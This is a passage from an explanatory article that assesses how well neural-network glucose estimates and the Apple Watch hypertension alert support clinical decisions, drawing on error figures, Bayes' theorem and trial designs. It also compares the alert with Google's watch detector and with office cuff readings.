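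The doctor may also care about the patient's usual control, not just her control in those two fortnights. In the Dutch sensor records described earlier, two-week and three-month values differed by 4.8 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points if the differences follow a bell curve. Including this variation at both visits raises the error in the change from 8.5 points to 12. Having similar meter errors at both visits doesn't reduce the added error, because it comes from real variation in her glucose from one fortnight to the next.

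If the doctor averages estimates from six fortnights before the change and six after it, independent network errors contribute 3.5 points instead of 8.5. But the doctor then has to wait 12 weeks after the change, about as long as an HbA1c test would take to show the full effect of the same treatment.

### Adjusting insulin

Insulin doses depend above all on avoiding low glucose, and the networks perform worst in that range. PACD-Net's average error of 1.6 percentage points in time below range equals 23 minutes a day. This error is 40% of the usual 4% limit on time below range and 160% of the 1% limit for older and high-risk patients.

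If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2 points. A patient who truly spends 6% of the time below range then has a 16% chance of an estimate under 4%. Her doctor might respond by raising her insulin to reduce her highs, which would give her more lows. For a frail patient, whose limit is 1%, the estimate is nearly useless for checking whether she is within it, since an ordinary error of 2 points could make a true 3% appear as 1%.

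Even perfect estimates of time in, above and below range would not show when a patient's glucose is high or low, which a doctor needs to know to adjust insulin doses. Two patients might both spend 60% of the time in range, 36% above it and 4% below it. One is low in the early morning and high after dinner, and needs less insulin overnight and more with dinner. The other is low after dinner and high overnight, and needs the opposite. A doctor who saw only these percentages would have even odds of choosing the wrong change. The patients' fingerstick readings, with their times, would be more useful here than the network's summary of them.

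A 14-day summary also can't show whether a patient will have a low tonight. Suppose she spends 3% of the fortnight, about ten hours, below range. If her lows last 81 minutes each, she has seven or eight, or roughly one every other day. A useful warning must distinguish the nights with a low from the nights without one. But a warning based on the summary would be nearly the same every evening, because each new six-hour night replaces less than 2% of the record.

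Her risk tonight also depends on insulin, food and exercise, and the network has no information about them. A CGM can warn her because it tracks her glucose through the night and sounds an alarm when the level falls.

### How the Apple Watch alert works

Apple built its hypertension alert for only one of these uses, screening. The FDA cleared it in September 2025 for adults aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of hypertension and aren't pregnant. The watch needs no cuff reading and shows no blood pressure values, so it can't score well by repeating a cuff reading, as the watch with the dead sensor did. It only sends a notification when it finds possible hypertension. The clearance documents, reproduced by Innolitics, rule out using it to diagnose hypertension or to monitor treatment.

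Apple (2025) describes the method in *Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch*. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of the light signal while the wearer sits still. The software then works in three steps:

- A deep neural network reduces each recording to a set of features. It learned to do this from the sensor data of more than 86,000 people, without any blood pressure readings.
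- Simple linear models turn the features into a risk score. Apple trained them on people who had also taken cuff readings at home, more than 9,800 in the whole development dataset.
- The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days, and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold.

This design reduces the need for reference data because only the linear models needed cuff readings. The much larger network learned from recordings that watches had already collected. Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare, accepting that the watch would miss more people with hypertension.

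### Thirty days of cuff readings

Apple tested the finished feature on people who had no diagnosis of hypertension, some recruited because of high past readings or other risk factors. Participants wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure with an upper-arm cuff twice a day for 30 days. The reference was the average of those cuff readings, up to 60 per person. This average is much steadier than a reference from one clinic visit, but it doesn't include blood pressure during sleep.

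A participant counted as having hypertension if the average was at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 diastolic. Of the 1,863 people in the analysis, 585 met this definition. The alert's sensitivity, the share of people with hypertension who received one, was 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%). Its specificity, the share of people without hypertension who received none, was 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%).

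| Average home blood pressure (mmHg) | People | Received an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 systolic and below 80 diastolic | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated: 120 to 129 systolic and below 80 diastolic | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130 to 134 systolic or 80 to 84 diastolic | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension: at least 135 systolic or 85 diastolic | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

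The share of people alerted rises with each blood pressure category, so the score contains information about blood pressure. More than half of the 99 false alerts went to people with elevated blood pressure, who might benefit from a check anyway. But 130 people with stage 2 hypertension, almost half of that group, wore the watch for a month without an alert. Apple writes that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the 41% figure.

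Some of the information may come from age and build. After adjustment for blood pressure and other characteristics, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and sensitivity in people with a body mass index of 30 or less was 0.67 times that in heavier people. Apple suggests that older and heavier users may have more advanced disease. The pulse signal may also reflect age and weight, and the model may use them to predict hypertension, which is more common in older and heavier people. A prediction from age, sex and body mass index alone, tested on the same participants, would show how much the watch adds, but Apple's paper doesn't include one.

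Apple also followed people for two years and analyzed six separate 30-day periods. Among 187 people without hypertension, 86.4% never received an alert. If each period had carried an independent 7.7% risk of a false alert, only about 62% would have avoided one. A person's score apparently tends to stay high or low from month to month. As a result, fewer people get false alerts, but the watch will probably also often keep missing hypertension that it missed in the first month.

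### The 366 people left out

Apple enrolled 2,229 people and analyzed 1,863. The other 366, or 16%, had too little usable data from the watch or the cuff, or had seriously departed from the study's instructions. Apple doesn't say how many people were excluded for each reason.

Exclusion rates differed by race and skin type. Black participants made up 20.4% of those enrolled (about 455 people) and 17.2% of those analyzed (about 320), so around 30% of them were excluded, compared with 13% of white participants. About a third of people with the two darkest of six skin types were excluded. A weaker light signal from darker skin could explain some of this difference, but so could missed cuff readings.

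The reason people were excluded matters because the watch sends no alert when it collects too little data. If the excluded people had hypertension at the same rate as everyone else, about 115 of them had it. Including them would put the watch's sensitivity between 34% (241 out of 700), if it would have alerted none of them, and 51%, if it would have alerted all of them. The low end is more relevant for people whose signal is too weak, because the watch can't detect their hypertension.

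The published table also contains an error. It lists women as 43.1% of the people enrolled and 54.5% of those analyzed. These percentages imply about 961 women before the exclusions and 1,015 after, which is impossible. The 43.1% may be the share of men, but readers can't check this from the paper.

Apple concludes that sensitivity and specificity showed no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone after adjustment. These comparisons include only people with enough data, and some are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Sensitivity was 1.42 times as high in non-Asian participants as in Asian participants, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35, so the true ratio could be above 2. Apple's conclusion also doesn't cover ethnicity, and sensitivity was significantly higher in Hispanic participants than in others, by a factor of 1.41.

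### What an alert means

A user who gets an alert wants to know how likely she is to have hypertension. That depends on the alert's accuracy and on how common undiagnosed hypertension is among people like her. If that share is $p$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{hypertension} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.412\,p}{0.412\,p + 0.077\,(1-p)}$$

In Apple's study, $p$ was 31.4% and 241 of the 340 alerts, or 71%, were correct. In a population where only one person in ten has undiagnosed hypertension, the same formula gives 37% correct alerts. Out of 1,000 people in that population, 41 would get a correct alert and about 69 a false one.

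*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) expresses the same results as likelihood ratios. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, so it is fairly strong evidence of the condition. A month without an alert multiplies the odds by 0.64, which is weak evidence against it.

In February 2026, Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues there and at the University of Utah published an analysis in *JAMA* that applied Apple's sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey. Cohen also co-wrote the American Heart Association's statement on cuffless devices. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, the 3,983 eligible participants represented 127 million American adults who weren't pregnant and had no known hypertension.

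In the whole group, 69% of alerts would be correct, and 21% of people without an alert would have hypertension. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* shows that the results varied widely between groups. The first row of this table is the invented group from the calculation above, and the other rows come from the analysis.

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
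|---|---|---|---|
| One person in ten has hypertension | 10% | 37% | 7% |
| Adults under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Adults aged 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

An older person who gets no alert still has a one-in-three chance of hypertension, more than twice the chance a young adult has before putting on the watch.

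These percentages imply that about 30% of the 127 million adults, or 37 million people, have undiagnosed hypertension. If everyone eligible wore the watch, about 15 million of them would get an alert and 22 million wouldn't. Another 7 million people would get a false alert. These figures are upper limits, since the United States has only about 30 million Apple Watch users. Those users may also be younger or healthier than the survey's participants.

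The figures for each group are consistent with the same sensitivity and specificity for everybody, although Apple found differences by age. This simplification probably has a modest effect. If sensitivity were 53% and specificity 86% in people aged 60 and over, which would fit Apple's ratios, an alert would raise their chance of hypertension from 45% to 76% instead of 81%. The absence of an alert would lower it to 31% instead of 34%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Apple's estimates may not fully capture the feature's performance.

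### False reassurance

According to the analysis, people who get no alert may skip a proper check. Cohen has seen signs of this among her patients, several of whom responded to a diagnosis of hypertension with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" (Healthcare Brew, *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say*, 2026).

Cohen also thinks Apple gave too much priority to avoiding false alerts. A false alarm about cancer can lead to costly and invasive tests, but a false alarm about hypertension leads to a blood pressure check, which most people should be having anyway. On this view, Apple should lower the threshold and accept more false alerts to find more cases. The same reasoning favored the higher cutoff for lending out glucose sensors. However, users may start to ignore an alert that is often wrong, and Lin notes that some may become needlessly anxious.

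An editorial on the analysis went further and called the feature "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening", as quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*. The editorial argued that a screening test should be good at ruling out a disease and that this feature isn't.

The Independent asked Apple for comment and printed no response. Apple already says that the feature isn't meant to diagnose hypertension and that not everyone with the condition will get an alert, which the watch tells users during setup. Apple (2026) recommends that anyone who gets an alert use a cuff to measure their blood pressure for seven days and show the results to a doctor. In its 2025 paper, the company also contrasts the alert with a screening test, because the alert works in the background for people who aren't checking their blood pressure.

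Apple's defense is reasonable if people conclude nothing from the lack of an alert, but it doesn't address those who are reassured despite the notice. Whether the alert does more good than harm depends on how many such people there are. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with undiagnosed hypertension, half would have had a cuff check this year without the watch. The watch alerts 412 of the 1,000, including 206 who would otherwise have gone unchecked. If half of those 206 act on the alert, that adds 103 checks. Of the 588 who get no alert, 294 would have had a check without the watch. The watch then reduces the total number of checks only if more than 35% of those 294 are reassured enough to skip theirs. If only one in five of the 206 acts on the alert, the break-even point falls to 14%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so an accuracy study can't show which is closer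 to the truth.

Doctors can reduce the harm without any new data. Adam Bress of the University of Utah, the analysis's senior author, advises them to follow up an alert with a careful cuff measurement in the office and then consider home or 24-hour monitoring. People without an alert should keep to the normal schedule of a check every year from age 40 and every three to five years for younger adults with no other risk factors.

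### Compared with an office reading

The usual alternative to the watch is a cuff reading in a doctor's office, which also misses some people with hypertension. Healthcare Brew cites a 2023 study in which high-quality office measurements identified 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension. A newer study found a lower figure and compared the watch directly with office readings.

In November 2026, Google researchers and a clinical partner from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a hypertension detector for a consumer watch in *Nature* (DeGeurin, 2026, *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better*). The detector uses the light signal, wrist movement and the wearer's height, with no cuff calibration. 赵 (2026) describes the results in the Chinese news article *智能手表也能检测高血压了*. The researchers trained the system on nearly 500,000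 hours of recordings from 2,109 people. They then compared it with office cuff readings in 196 others, using 24-hour monitoring as the reference for both.

The watch's sensitivity was 65.8% and the office cuff's was 55.3%, and both had a specificity of 90%. The difference in sensitivity wasn't statistically significant. The percentages would fit 50 and 42 people out of 76, or 25 and 21 out of 38, so the comparison used very few patients and can't establish that the two methods are equally good. The researchers don't propose replacing the cuff.

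The design is still better suited to the decision than Apple's, because it tests the new method against the one doctors already use. Office readings can also give false reassurance. In a group where 30% have hypertension, a person with a normal office reading still has an 18% chance of having it, assuming a sensitivity of 55.3% and a specificity of 90%, compared with 21% after a month without an Apple alert. These figures come from different people and different references, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one normal office reading is weaker reassurance than many patients assume.

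For the same reasons, Google's 65.8% doesn't show that its system is better than Apple's at 41.2%. Apple's figure may also be out of date. *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in August that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade to the alert. A month later, Apple warned that its newest watches might launch without the alert while it waited for further clearances, according to MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026). The original clearance lets Apple make certain changes, such as retraining the model or adding demographic data, without a new submission if tests show that the new version performs no worse. To test new hardware, participants would wear an old watch on one wrist and a new one on the other for a month, swapping them halfway through.

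### Testing the decision itself

Apple's study measured whether alerts matched cuff readings, and the *JAMA* analysis calculated what would follow if they matched equally well nationwide. Neither measured whether people got treatment sooner or had fewer strokes. A trial could randomly turn the alert on for some watch users and off for others, then compare how many in each group receive a diagnosis, start treatment and lower their blood pressure. The result would include both the benefit to people who act on an alert and the effect of false reassurance on those who skip a check because they didn't get one.

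REPLACE-BG provides this kind of evidence for glucose because it randomized patients to two ways of deciding on insulin doses. Its result supports dosing from the sensor it tested, in similar patients, far more directly than an error figure could.

A clinic without sensors could run a similar trial of PACD-Net or DPA-Net. Doctors would see the network's estimates for a randomly chosen half of their patients and treat the other half using fingersticks and HbA1c alone. The outcomes would be HbA1c and severe lows, which the clinic can record without a CGM. If HbA1c has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, two groups of about 235 patients each would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

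Such a trial wouldn't measure the estimates' accuracy, and a good result could come partly from doctors paying closer attention to patients with a new number in their records. Showing doctors a simple count of fingersticks in range for the comparison group would help separate the effect of this attention from that of the estimates. Severe lows are much rarer than changes in HbA1c, so 235 patients per group might be too few to detect an increase in them. Since underestimated lows are the main danger, the investigators would need a larger trial or a rule that no doctor raises a patient's insulin because of the estimate alone.
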